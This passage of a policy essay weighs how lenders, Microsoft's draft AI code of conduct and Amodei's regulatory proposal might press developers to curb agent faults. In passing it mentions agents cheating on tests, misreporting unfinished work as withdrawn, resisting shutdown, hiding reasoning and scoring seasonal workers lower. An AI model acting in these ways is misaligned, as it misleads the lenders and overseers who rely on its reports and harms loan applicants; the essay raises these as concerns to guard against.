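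Buyers also need a realistic option to switch models. The lender can switch to another hosted model by changing its software and repeating its tests, which may take months. Switching won't help if every leading model has the same fault. Scores in Gray Swan's tests vary widely, so buyers have more bargaining power over agent conduct than they would if all the models cheated equally often.

### Microsoft's draft code

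Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 show where pressure on training might come from next. One is the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published in September for the models it develops itself. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft forbids these models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. A model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026).

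That last rule matches what a lender wants from its agent. If an agent had a target of 50 completed files a day and finished only 40, it would have to report 40 instead of marking the other ten as withdrawn. The rule would also settle a conflict in training, where an agent often scores better for finishing than for stopping. To apply it, Microsoft would have to reward an agent for giving up when it should, and measure whether it gives up too often.

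The ban on hiding reasoning would help a lender less. It might prevent deliberate concealment, but written reasoning can leave out a deciding factor even without any intent to hide it.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models is weak evidence of what customers can achieve. Microsoft has a commercial motive, because it sells software to companies that care about control. But it published the draft while Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development, so safety concerns and publicity could explain it just as well. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft hadn't yet used it in training when it published the draft. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, so a lender that rents GPT-6 through Microsoft wouldn't benefit.

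The draft will become better evidence if Microsoft trains a model on it and publishes the results. Useful results would include how often the model stopped when it should have, how often it stopped when it could safely have continued, and whether the training data resembled the tests. Buyers could then decide whether following the rule was worth leaving some work unfinished.

### Amodei's proposal

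Amodei's November essay proposes a law for developers of the most advanced models. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It would also limit how far AI could speed up its own development and let the government block risky training. Anthropic committed in September to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and has since begun working with them. Amodei adds that a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the rest of the industry.

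Such a law would help most with assurance about hidden dispositions. Outside evaluators, unlike buyers, could compare copies of a model from different stages of training, read its training records and check whether the developer had trained it on cases like those in the tests. If the government could also delay or stop a model because of their findings, the developer would have a strong reason to address the problem in training instead of just improving its report.

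The law might still do little for lenders. Amodei's main concerns are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. An evaluator who spent months checking whether a model would help build a weapon might not notice that it gave lower scores to seasonal workers. A training method that made models more honest in general could help with both problems, but a lender couldn't assume that it had.

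It's also uncertain whether the proposal will become law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as "chilly". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf raises a related concern about Amodei's earlier essay. He argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. A company in that position might favour tests that its own models already pass.

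Karpf and Amodei agree that the market isn't enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", but also hopes to make companies compete on safety. Karpf thinks a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment will produce the worst outcomes. If they are right, the choice of tests should not be left to the developers. A regulator could ask lenders and loan applicants which faults matter most, and include those in the tests alongside the catastrophic risks.
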